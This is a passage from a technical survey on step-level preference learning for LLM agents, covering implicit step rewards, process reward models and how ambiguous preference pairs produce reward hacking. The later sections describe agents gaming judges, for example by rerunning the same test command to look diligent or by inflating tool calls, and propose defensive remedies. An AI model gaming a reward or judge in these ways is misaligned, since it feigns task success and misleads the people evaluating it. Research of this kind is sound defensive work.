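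A step pair contains two actions from the same state, such as "pick 66 x 66" and "buy now" on the same product page. A trajectory pair contains two whole attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, such as the human shopper's eight-step attempt and the trained agent's three-step attempt.

People can supply step-level preference pairs directly. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes simulated characters whose outputs people accepted or rejected one decision at a time. The model was first trained to imitate the accepted outputs, then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected ones.

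Tree search can produce step pairs without people. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, used it for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The search tried three next steps from each state and ran for 64 rounds per question. Each step's score was

V = Q̄ + 0.3 × r̂

Q̄ depends mainly on how well the final answers reached from that step matched the reference answer, with a discount for longer attempts. r̂ is 1 if a PRM rated the step sound and 0 if not. The PRM is meant to catch answers that are correct by luck, because an agent can retrieve the wrong document and still guess correctly.

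Kim and colleagues paired steps that shared a parent in the tree and kept a pair only if the better step also led to clearly better answers. The PRM could therefore remove a misleading pair but probably couldn't reverse one. The filtering left 15,877 pairs from 2,866 questions, and more than half of the pairs compared two searches.

A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with DPO on these pairs averaged 34.5% exact match over five question sets. The outcome-trained Search-R1 averaged 32.0%, and ReasonRAG, whose step pairs rely on final answers alone, averaged 32.6%. Imitating only the winning steps gave 30.2%, so the losing steps were useful too. The PRM's contribution is less certain. Removing it lowered the average to 32.7%, but raising its weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average further, to 31.4%, and a weight of 1 gave 33.4%.

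Step pairs go out of date as the agent changes. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) describes a dialogue agent that generates new pairs after every round of DPO by simulating how the conversation would continue after different replies. This method has to return to earlier states, whereas trajectory pairs need only finished attempts, which GRPO already collects.

### Deriving the implicit step reward

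DPO works on whole trajectories in the same way as on single actions. Let π_φ be the model that will serve as the PRM, and π_old a frozen reference model. For a successful trajectory τ⁺ and a failed one τ⁻ at the same task x, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π_φ(τ⁺ | x) / π_old(τ⁺ | x)] − β log [π_φ(τ⁻ | x) / π_old(τ⁻ | x)] )

The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps. At each step, the model chooses an action and the environment replies:

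π(τ | x) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The environment's reply depends on the action but not on which model chose it, so P is the same for both models and cancels in the ratio. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

β log [π_φ(τ | x) / π_old(τ | x)] = Σₜ β log [π_φ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)]

Each term in the sum is an implicit step reward:

rₜ = β log [π_φ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)]

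Putting these terms back into the loss gives a Bradley–Terry model in which a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards:

P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ( Σₜ rₜ⁺ − Σₜ rₜ⁻ )

For example, suppose the old policy picks the correct size 60% of the time and buys at once 40% of the time, and after training on pairs, the PRM gives these actions probabilities of 84% and 16%. With β = 0.05, the reward for picking the size is 0.05 × log(0.84 / 0.60) ≈ +0.017, and the reward for buying at once is 0.05 × log(0.16 / 0.40) ≈ −0.046.

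*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that, in mathematics, a model trained this way on whole solutions also provides step scores. Adding step labels to the training did not improve the model further. *AgentRM* (2025) applied the same log-ratio to agents, fitting the total to a progress score from the environment.

### iStar's training loop

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use implicit step rewards while the agent is learning. Their method, iStar, trains the agent and a PRM side by side. Each round has four stages:

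1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the outcome check sorts them into successes and failures.
2. The PRM from the previous round scores every step with the formula for rₜ, where π_old is the agent that made the attempts.
3. The PRM trains on pairs of successes and failures, using the trajectory loss above.
4. The agent trains on a combination of two advantages.

The first, A_attempt, is the usual GRPO advantage. The second compares the step's implicit reward with those of all steps in the group's attempts:

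A_step = (rₜ − mean(r)) / std(r)

A = A_attempt + α × A_step

Liu and colleagues set α = 1. If all eight attempts at a task fail, A_attempt is zero, but A_step can still differ between steps because the PRM was trained on other tasks.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments with a decision model, comparing every step with the group average discouraged the shopping agent from buying. Implicit rewards should have less of this problem, because they compare each action's probability with the probability the old policy gave it in the same state. In any state, the log-ratio averaged over the old policy's choices equals minus the KL divergence between the two models, which is close to zero while the models remain similar. Purchases therefore shouldn't score far below searches on average.

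### Results on shopping and puzzles

The table shows average success rates over three runs and the variation between runs. For these results, Liu and colleagues added iStar to RLOO, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others. PRIME gives an implicit reward to every token. In VisualSokoban, the agent sees a picture of a box-pushing puzzle on a 6 × 6 grid.

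| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The gain over RLOO is clear in both environments, but the gain over GiGPO is clear only on VisualSokoban. On WebShop it is within the variation between runs. Each figure is a run's best validation score, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is and probably favours the unstable methods most.

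iStar matched RLOO's WebShop score after 105 training steps, about half as many as RLOO needed. Training a second model adds some computation, but generating the attempts takes up most of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tested changes to the method, with one run of each version:

| Version | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (RLOO) | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| The puzzle's own points for each move | not applicable | 87.5 |
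| Implicit rewards added to the final reward before computing advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| An implicit reward for every token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Keeping the two advantages separate and scoring whole steps both seem to help. However, the iStar run in this table scored 2.6 points above iStar's three-run WebShop average, so the true gaps are probably smaller. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On WebShop, success fell to 79.7% with α = 0.5 and 78.1% with α = 2, which is little better than RLOO. Adding a KL penalty to keep the agent close to its starting point lowered success to 82.8%.

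### Results on open-ended dialogue

Trajectory pairs require only a way to rank attempts, so the task doesn't need a correct answer. In SOTOPIA, two agents with private goals hold a conversation, and a language model rates from 0 to 10 how well each achieved its goal. Liu and colleagues counted conversations scoring above 6 as successes. GiGPO can compare few steps here because two conversations rarely reach the same state.

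On the hard scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%. The 0.14-point gain is close to the variation between runs, while the 0.48-point gain is well above it. A language model rated the conversations in both training and testing, so part of the gain could come from learning what the judge rates highly.

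Training the agent directly on trajectory pairs worked much less well. With DPO on fresh pairs, the same model scored 6.68 when talking to itself, more than a point below its score with GRPO.

### What trajectory pairs leave undetermined

A trajectory label constrains only the difference between the two attempts' total rewards. Suppose a successful attempt has three steps (search, pick the size, buy) and the failed attempt in the pair has a total reward of 0. Step rewards of (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and even (5, −4, 0) all give the successful attempt a total of 1, so they all predict the label with the same probability, σ(1) ≈ 73%.

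The loss is the same for these answers, but they would train the agent differently. If these three steps were the only ones in the group, the search would get a step advantage of +1.41 under (1, 0, 0) and −0.71 under (0, 0, 1).

Liu and colleagues prove, essentially by the derivation above, that their objective is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model with a step-wise reward function. The proof shows that the log-ratios are step rewards whose totals model the preferences, but not that they are the only such rewards or that each one equals the step's effect on the outcome. For example, a PRM that gave all the credit to the first search could satisfy the same equation.

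More pairs can help identify which steps account for the preference if the attempts share steps. If two attempts are identical until the agent picks a size, the rewards for the earlier steps cancel, and the label reflects only the steps from that choice onward. If the attempts also end soon afterwards, the trajectory pair is almost as informative as a step pair.

Attempts that combine the same steps differently also help. Suppose the agent makes a good query G or a bad query B, then picks the right size R or the wrong size W. If G followed by R beats B followed by W, either the query or the size could explain the result. Now add a second pair, in which B followed by R beats G followed by W:

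r(G) + r(R) > r(B) + r(W)

r(B) + r(R) > r(G) + r(W)

Adding the two lines cancels the queries and leaves r(R) > r(W), so the size must get some of the credit. This argument uses the same idea as Jia and colleagues' theorem and has the same weakness, because it assumes that picking the right size earns the same reward after either query. iStar's PRM takes the history as input, so it could give a different reward after each query. Only its tendency to treat similar histories alike links the two rewards.

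An action's reward also can't exceed β log(1 / π_old), because π_φ is at most 1. A click that the old policy was nearly certain to make can therefore get almost no credit. But an action in iStar includes the agent's written reasoning, and any particular wording of a long passage is very unlikely, so the limit has little effect and credit can go to the wording rather than the click.

iStar's results suggest that its step rewards contain useful information, but success rates don't show whether the right steps got the credit. A developer can check this in a simulation by comparing the PRM's ranking of actions with the results of rollouts from a few dozen restored states. In Sokoban, a solver can also identify pushes that make the puzzle impossible, which the PRM should score low.

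### Training the score on every partial attempt

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, studied this problem in mathematics. They point out that training constrains the log-ratio only as a total, so the credit for individual tokens and steps is "only weakly identified". Their remedy, IPVRM, trains the running score at every point in a solution:

v(t) = (β / t) Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ log [π_φ(yᵢ | sᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ | sᵢ)]

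Here yᵢ is the i-th token, sᵢ is the text before it, and π_ref is the reference model. Dividing by t keeps long solutions from getting extreme scores. For every t, the loss is

−log σ(v(t) − m) if the final answer is correct

−log [1 − σ(v(t) + m)] if it is wrong

The margin m pushes the scores of successful and failed solutions further apart. A step's reward is the change in the undivided sum from the start of the step to its end.

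In the three-step example, the step rewards (1, 0, 0) give running totals of 1, 1 and 1, while (0, 0, 1) gives 0, 0 and 1. If half of the attempts that begin with the same search fail, the total after that search should be near 0. Unlike the trajectory loss, IPVRM's loss therefore penalizes (1, 0, 0). In effect, IPVRM estimates the chance of success from each state, as Choudhury's method does, but stores the estimate in a log-ratio.

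Gao and colleagues compared IPVRM with a model trained by DPO on pairs of whole solutions, which is close to what iStar does with trajectories. The first two result columns show how accurately each model chooses among finished solutions. The last two show how well each model locates errors within solutions, as an F1 score out of 100.

| Base model | Choosing, DPO | Choosing, IPVRM | Locating errors, DPO | Locating errors, IPVRM |
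|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The two methods are almost equally good at ranking finished solutions, but IPVRM is better at locating errors. We would expect this if trajectory labels determine the total reward but not the individual step rewards. Some of the difference may instead be due to formatting, which differed between the solutions in the error test and the training data.

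IPVRM's rewards also worked better than the DPO model's in reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 33.5% for GRPO with the outcome reward alone, 34.3% with the DPO model's rewards added, and 36.3% with IPVRM's added instead. It reached 37.7% when Gao and colleagues also used IPVRM's scores to update likely tokens that the model hadn't sampled. With Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO model's rewards reduced accuracy from 14.5% to 14.0%, while IPVRM's raised it to 16.3%.

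The rewards for individual tokens are still very noisy. When Gao and colleagues tried 2,500 possible next tokens and completed each solution once, the correlation between a token's reward and the result was only 0.02. The low correlation is partly unavoidable, because a single completion is a poor measure of a token's value. They tested only mathematics, where the next state is always the text so far plus one token, so it is still unclear how much IPVRM would help agents.

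### Reading progress from existing checkpoints

A developer may be able to get a log-ratio without training a PRM at all. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model that has already been through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself. They call the result the progress advantage:

A*(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

They prove that this equals the advantage of action a under the best possible policy, if π* is that policy for a reward with a KL penalty towards π_ref. The result holds even when the environment responds at random, but the log-ratio then no longer gives the reward itself:

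r(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + V*(s) − E[V*(s′)]

E[V*(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. When each action has only one possible result, the V* terms cancel over a whole attempt except for the starting value, so the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus that value, which is the same for every attempt at the task. When results are random, the differences between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state the agent actually reaches don't cancel. For example, if an agent opens the right listing and finds that the item has just sold out, the final reward falls, but the progress advantage of opening the listing stays the same.

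That is useful for judging decisions but creates a problem for learning from trajectory pairs. When one attempt beats another by luck, DPO on trajectories attributes the difference to the agent's actions. This doesn't happen in WebShop and Sokoban because their actions have fixed results, but in SOTOPIA the other speaker's replies can vary.

Oh and colleagues used the progress advantage to choose one of eight attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time, against 54.7% for an average attempt and 54.9% for attempts chosen by the best of the trained reward models. Perfect choices would have given 67.5%. Most of the gain came from WebShop and an airline customer-service benchmark. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks, the chosen attempts did slightly worse than a single attempt without random sampling (91.8% against 94.8%).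 Oh and colleagues also picked the best way of averaging token scores for each task, which favours their method, although a fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

The method depends on having the right reference model, and companies rarely release the exact checkpoint that reinforcement learning started from. Oh and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a 3-billion-parameter agent themselves and using the method to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, the method chose a successful attempt every time with the true starting checkpoint as the reference, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points with an earlier base model. In a version of FrozenLake where moves sometimes fail at random, the choice of reference hardly mattered, and the method fell far short of perfect selection even with the true checkpoint.

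Developers who run their own reinforcement learning can keep the starting checkpoint. With a released model, the log-ratio reflects whatever its maker rewarded, which may not match the developer's task. Oh et al. used these scores to select and monitor attempts, not to train an agent, so their results don't show whether the scores would stay reliable if a policy learned to exploit them.

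## How ambiguous preference pairs lead to reward hacking

A preference pair is ambiguous when its label doesn't reflect a real difference in quality, or doesn't show which difference the label is based on. If the labels on such pairs are random, their errors tend to cancel out. But if an irrelevant trait, such as the number of tool calls, biases the labels in one direction, the reward model learns to reward that trait. An agent can often exploit this by increasing the trait without doing the task any better.

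### Five kinds of ambiguous pair

| Kind | Example from the shopping task | Problem with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equal value | The agent can search for "66 x 66 blackout shades" or "blackout shades 66 x 66", and both queries find the right listing | Either choice of winner is arbitrary |
| Conflicting merits | One attempt buys shades in the right size but the wrong colour, and the other gets the colour right but not the size | The winner depends on which option the labeller cares about more |
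| Noise or an inconsistent judge | Two actions are equally good, but one succeeds in five of eight rollouts and the other in three | Another set of rollouts could reverse the label |
| Better steps in the losing attempt | The loser starts with the better query but picks grey, while the winner starts with the worse query, recovers and picks white | The label favours the worse query |
| Irrelevant difference | The winner buys the right shades after opening three details pages that it didn't need | The label doesn't show whether the purchase or the extra pages mattered |

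WebShop's outcome reward can't be used to rank an attempt with the right size but the wrong colour against one with the right colour but the wrong size. If the request has one attribute, two options and a price limit, and everything else matches, both attempts score 0.75.

Small models are often inconsistent judges. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare an answer with a deliberately damaged copy, then swapped the order and asked again. In English, the model gave the same verdict both times for only 63% of pairs, though this figure is rough because the test used only ten original answers. Each of these pairs had a right answer, and we would expect a judge to be at least as inconsistent when neither answer is better.

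### How sampling noise becomes a label

In the earlier calculation with eight rollouts per action, the measured success rates of two actions that both succeed half the time differed by at least 0.25 in about 45% of comparisons. A trainer who labels every pair with a gap that large would therefore mark one action as better in nearly half of these comparisons, even though the two are equally good. Requiring a gap of at least 0.5 reduces this to about 8%.

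The stricter margin also discards many real differences. The table shows how often a pair gets a label under each rule.

| True success rates | Gap of at least 0.25 | Gap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 45% meaningless | 8% meaningless |
| 60% and 40% | 53% right, 6% wrong | 17% right, 0.5% wrong |
| 75% and 25% | 92% right, 0.2% wrong | 63% right, under 0.1% wrong |

Suppose that in half of 1,000 candidate pairs the two options have equal true rates, and in the other half they have true rates of 60% and 40%. With a margin of 0.25, the trainer gets about 520 labels, 51% of which are right. Raising the margin to 0.5 leaves about 124 labels, 67% of which are right. The stricter rule therefore loses more than two-thirds of the correct labels, and a third of the remaining labels are still meaningless or wrong.

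More rollouts work better but take more compute. With 32 rollouts for each action, a margin of 0.25 labels only about 6% of the equal pairs and still gives the right label to 39% of the 60/40 pairs.

Meaningless labels waste training, but they don't consistently favour any trait. Suppose the two sides of each pair are equally good but differ by one tool call. Fitting a reward to 100 such pairs typically gives tool calls a weight of about 0.2, positive or negative, by chance alone. With 10,000 pairs, the typical size of that weight falls to about 0.02.

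### How a small bias becomes an exploitable reward

Now suppose a judge labels the equal pairs and picks the side with the extra tool call 60% of the time. If the number of calls is the only consistent difference between the sides, the Bradley–Terry model fits these labels best when

σ(w) = 0.6, so w = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

where w is the reward for each extra call. By comparison, a real difference in quality that labellers recognise 90% of the time is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Six extra calls are enough to outweigh it. Ten extra calls are worth 4.1, and the model would predict that a worse attempt with ten extra calls has an 87% chance of beating the better one.

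This calculation assumes that the reward grows by the same amount with every call. The pairs in the data differ by only one call, so they don't show what happens at ten. A neural reward model's output might level off sooner, but nothing in these pairs would cause that.

If half of the pairs are clear, with the better side winning 90% of the time regardless of length, the weight on length, w, falls only to about 0.3. The model already assigns a high probability to the better side of each clear pair, so a small reward for length barely changes how well it fits those pairs.

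The path from a label to bad behaviour has three links:

1. A judge with no good reason to prefer either attempt picks the longer one. Minimum margins and dropping pairs are meant to prevent such labels.
2. Fitting the reward model turns these labels into a positive weight on tool calls. Explicit ties, soft labels and matched pairs act here.
3. Training the agent against the reward model makes tool calls more likely, whether or not they help. A direct penalty on useless calls acts here.

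*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how this kind of reward hacking can occur in agents. A language model judge checks whether the agent has repeatedly fixed and retested code, but the agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The paper proposes automatic checks that penalise repeated commands and commands with no effect. These checks never add to the reward, so the agent can't increase its reward by satisfying them.

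Collecting more pairs from the same biased judge doesn't help. With 100 pairs, the estimate of w would be 0.41 give or take 0.2, and with 10,000 it would be 0.41 give or take 0.02. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved a more general version of this for DPO, using a simplified policy that depends on a weighted sum of features. They found two ways in which an irrelevant trait gets a weight:

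- Winners have more of the trait than losers on average, as in the example above.
- The trait and real quality vary together across pairs, so some of the weight that belongs to quality goes to the trait.

Moya and colleagues also tested DPO on choices between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with the better choice in the training data. The trained model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data but only 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. A test set from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the problem.

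### Evidence from text and video

Most of the evidence on ambiguous pairs comes from single responses or videos rather than agents. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way to make preference pairs for text. A larger model writes every winning response and a smaller model from the same family writes every losing one, so no judge is needed. However, any difference in the two models' habits then helps to predict the winner. If the larger model uses a trait in a share p₁ of its responses and the smaller one in a share p₂, the accuracy of guessing the winner from that trait alone is

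½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points predict the winner 75% of the time, regardless of the dataset's size.

Curci and colleagues took an existing dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and regenerated the responses with single pairs of models. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on the original data raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training it on the single-pair data lowered the score by an average of 0.14 points. Across their experiments, the models' accuracy at ranking winners above losers was about 27% higher on the single-pair data, so they were learning something that predicted the labels but didn't improve their answers.

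In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the winning response was longer 81% to 87% of the time. Length barely differed in the OLMo pairs, but formatting still indicated the winner. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one OLMo pair, and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

The original dataset used a judge and more models than the new ones, so the gap of about five points doesn't measure the effect of hidden habits alone. A further test drew responses from nine models without a judge. Compared with single pairs, this improved the average gain for three of four trained models (from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B, for example), but the results stayed well below those from the judged data. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so their evidence that these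 differences caused the poor results is indirect.

An agent developer could easily create the same problem by taking every winning attempt from a strong model and every losing one from the agent in training. The strong model's wording and number of calls would then predict the label, even on steps where its action was no better.

Ambiguity can also leave a reward model free to favour some good results over others for no good reason. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, trained reward models for generated video. Annotators marked each video as pass or fail, and the standard Bradley–Terry loss used pairs of one pass and one fail. This loss puts no limit on score differences between two passing videos, so a video with some irrelevant trait can get a much higher score than other good ones. Lian and colleagues added pairs of passing videos as ties, using the loss

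−½ log σ(r₁ − r₂) − ½ log σ(r₂ − r₁)

which is lowest when the two rewards are equal. They then trained a video generator against each reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Human fidelity after training | Motion quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained with ties led to better videos. Comparing accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer it. Both quality scores come from automatic evaluators, so they don't directly show how much people would prefer the new videos.

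Lian and colleagues didn't treat two failed videos as a tie, because one can be much worse than the other. Similarly, an agent's failed attempt that found the right listing isn't equal to one that never searched, though two attempts that both bought the right shades may be close to a tie.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tests more directly whether comparisons are easy to game. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge assessed one solution at a time. In the pairwise version, it compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it chose got a reward of 1 while the other got 0. The policy learned to exploit the pairwise judge faster than the baseline, even though Kenton and colleagues had thought that seeing a correct solution next to a wrong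 one might make the judge harder to fool. This happened because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

A possible explanation comes from the earlier formula for uniform groups. Two solutions are both correct or both wrong with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. In at least half of the comparisons, then, correctness can't decide the winner, and the judge has to choose on some other basis. The same is true of any pair of independent attempts by an agent at a pass-or-fail task. Kenton and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary and did not examine in detail what the policy had learned, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

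A trained preference model can have a related weakness if it learns each pair of responses separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares such a model with one that gives each response a single reward. The single reward draws on all of a response's comparisons, while the pairwise model estimates each preference from only that pair's labels. With the same number of labels, the pairwise model can therefore have larger errors for a policy to exploit. This mathematical example assumes that a single reward per response describes the true preferences correctly, so the result doesn't apply when the true preferences are circular.

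### Tests on agents

There are fewer direct tests on agents, and most compare pairs of whole attempts with pairs of actions from the same state. *SafeBranch* (2026) trains embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings, to avoid unsafe actions. Its main method compares a safe and an unsafe action from the same state. Two other versions apply the same DPO objective to whole attempts, and the second uses only pairs in which both attempts completed the task. Both versions scored close to the untrained agent on every test, and the first version's rate of safe successes fell to zero on one benchmark.

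*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pairing whole attempts lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, citing earlier work on a method called TGPO. It attributes the drop to penalising every step of a failed attempt for one bad decision.

These results show that pairs whose losing attempt contains good steps can make training ineffective, but they don't measure whether the agent learned to exploit an irrelevant trait. Pairs of whole attempts can still be useful, since iStar learned step rewards from such pairs and beat outcome-only training.

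No test described here varies the number of tool calls in an agent's ambiguous pairs and then checks whether the agent makes more useless calls. That experiment would be fairly easy to run in WebShop. A researcher could build three datasets from pairs of equally good purchases, labeling the attempt with more clicks as the winner in 50%, 60% or 70% of the pairs, and train an agent on each.

### Remedies in the data and the loss

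**Minimum margins and dropped pairs.** Choudhury's AgentPRM and several later methods for agents use only pairs whose values differ by at least a minimum amount. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) compares exploring with acting immediately by running rollouts after each action, and drops pairs with a small gap. It makes the labels less noisy by using a separate policy for these rollouts, trained on attempts with all backward moves removed. The labels therefore describe how well that policy would do, and an agent that can go back may benefit more from exploring than that policy does.

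*DEPO* (2025) leaves a gap between the reward ranges of good and bad attempts and discards the worst ones. It then rephrases the good attempts to use fewer words per step, deliberately making them shorter than the bad ones because efficiency is one of its goals. In another project, the same procedure could teach an agent to cut reasoning it needs.

Keeping only pairs whose scores differ by a minimum margin helps with sampling noise but can make bias worse. If a judge gives higher scores to longer attempts, the pairs with the largest score gaps will include those with the largest differences in length, and the filter will keep them.

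**Soft labels.** A soft label replaces "A is better" with a probability μ, and the loss becomes

−μ log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − μ) log σ(r_B − r_A)

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the reward gap is ln(μ / (1 − μ)). With an ordinary label, μ = 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Suppose one action succeeds in five of eight rollouts and the other in three of eight. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the first action has about an 83% chance of being better. The soft label μ is then about 0.83, and the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.6.

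Soft labels don't remove a judge's bias if they come from that judge. If the judge favours the longer side of a pair with probability 0.6 and the trainer uses 0.6 as the label, the fitted weight for length is still ln 1.5.

**Explicit ties.** A developer who knows that two attempts are equally good can set μ = 0.5 or assign the winner at random, which has the same effect on average. Moya and colleagues call this tie training. In their hotel test with reversed correlations, adding ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87%, while accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92%.

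The most useful ties are those in which the current model has a strong preference for one side. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, showed that for the same simplified kind of policy, a tie changes the weight of an irrelevant trait through the gradient

(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d

where d is the difference in the trait and m is the reward gap that the model currently sees. In the tool-call example, a tie with one extra call has m = 0.41, and a tie with ten extra calls has m = 4.1. The second tie pushes the weight down about 48 times as hard. If the model already gives both sides the same reward, training on the tie does nothing.

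Moya and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the hotel task and a second task, in which the model had to prefer safe responses. In the second task, they usually added more emojis to the safe response in training but fewer in the test. They made ties by replacing the irrelevant hotel details or removing the emojis. The table shows accuracy on tests where the correlations were reversed, after adding 500 ties to the training data.

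| Choice of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest reward gap | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The selection takes little compute because finding the reward gaps requires only one pass of each response through the trained model and the reference model.

The method relies on the ties being real. If a developer wrongly treats two attempts as equal, the model may show a large gap between them because one really is better, and the selection rule will favour those mistakes. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier paper, the researchers agree that tie training can't correct errors in the judgement used to identify ties. For an agent, a developer could make near-ties by adding a few useless clicks to a successful shopping attempt without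 changing the purchase. If speed matters, the shorter attempt should be labelled the winner instead.

Another way to use ties is to include them as a possible outcome in the preference model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two established extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. In one, the Rao–Kupper model, A wins with probability σ(r_A − r_B − c), B wins with probability σ(r_B − r_A − c), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With c = 1 and equal rewards, each side wins 27% of the time and 46% of comparisons are ties.

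In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse but didn't harm these versions. The tied pairs differ from those used in tie training, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefits found there. Moya and colleagues built their ties to vary in a known irrelevant trait and tested the model after the correlation had changed. Adding whatever close pairs a dataset happens to contain, with a winner for each, may not help.

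If a pair is matched so that both sides have the same number of tool calls, the reward for tool calls cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the pair can't increase that reward or reduce an existing preference for tool calls. Matching also covers only the traits the developer thought of. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) warns that equalising a trait's average between winners and losers isn't enough if the trait still varies with quality from pair to pair.

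Comparing actions taken from the same state removes differences in the earlier steps. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) builds preference pairs only from steps in failed attempts where a different action would have led to success. In reinforcement learning, *R³L* (2026) gets a similar effect by retrying an attempt from a chosen turn and leaving the shared earlier steps out of the update.

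| Remedy | Effect on sampling noise | Effect on a biased trait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin or dropping close pairs | Removes many meaningless labels | May keep the most biased pairs | Loses real but small differences |
| Soft labels | Limit the effect of uncertain pairs | None if the same biased judge supplies them | Require good estimates of uncertainty |
| Explicit ties | Replace arbitrary winners | Reduce the trait's weight if the sides differ in that trait | Someone must establish that the sides are equally good |
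| Matched pairs | None | Don't add to the trait's weight | Fewer pairs, or an environment that can return to earlier states |

A developer who has only rollout labels should start with more rollouts or soft labels. If a judge supplies the labels, it is more important to check the judge for bias and add tied pairs whose members differ in the traits it favours.

### The case for keeping close pairs

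Filtering out close pairs can remove some of the most informative data. If two attempts match until one picks 66 x 66 and the other picks 60 x 60, the pair shows which decision mattered. Pairing a perfect purchase with an attempt that never searched shows very little. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that are harder for the model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) used the model's implicit rewards to select pairs by difficulty, and got better reward models and policies than a method that selected pairs by margin.

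Other experiments favour large reward gaps. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) generated four images per prompt and trained on different pairs of them. The pairs with the largest gap gave the fastest progress and the best final result, and those with the smallest gap gave the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that small gaps worked poorly for text, although none of its datasets left the model worse than it started. Its best pairs usually combined responses two standard deviations above and below the average reward. These beat the usual pairing of the best response with the worst, so the largest possible gap isn't always ideal.

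These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "close" can mean three things. The two sides of a pair can contain almost the same actions, the current model can fail to distinguish them reliably, or they can be almost equal in true quality. Only near-equal quality makes the label meaningless. The choice between 66 x 66 and 60 x 60 may be close in the first two senses, but its label is clear because only one size fits the request.

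Strict margins also discard a larger share of the useful pairs as an agent improves. An agent that already succeeds 90% of the time has few decisions left that change its chances of success by 50 percentage points, so a margin of 0.5 would discard most of what it still has to learn. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that DPO can't reliably promote very good responses if the pairs don't include any, however clear the preferences are. A developer should therefore use extra rollouts or human checks to settle close pairs of good attempts, and drop only those that remain undecided.

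## Checking step labels and preference pairs before training

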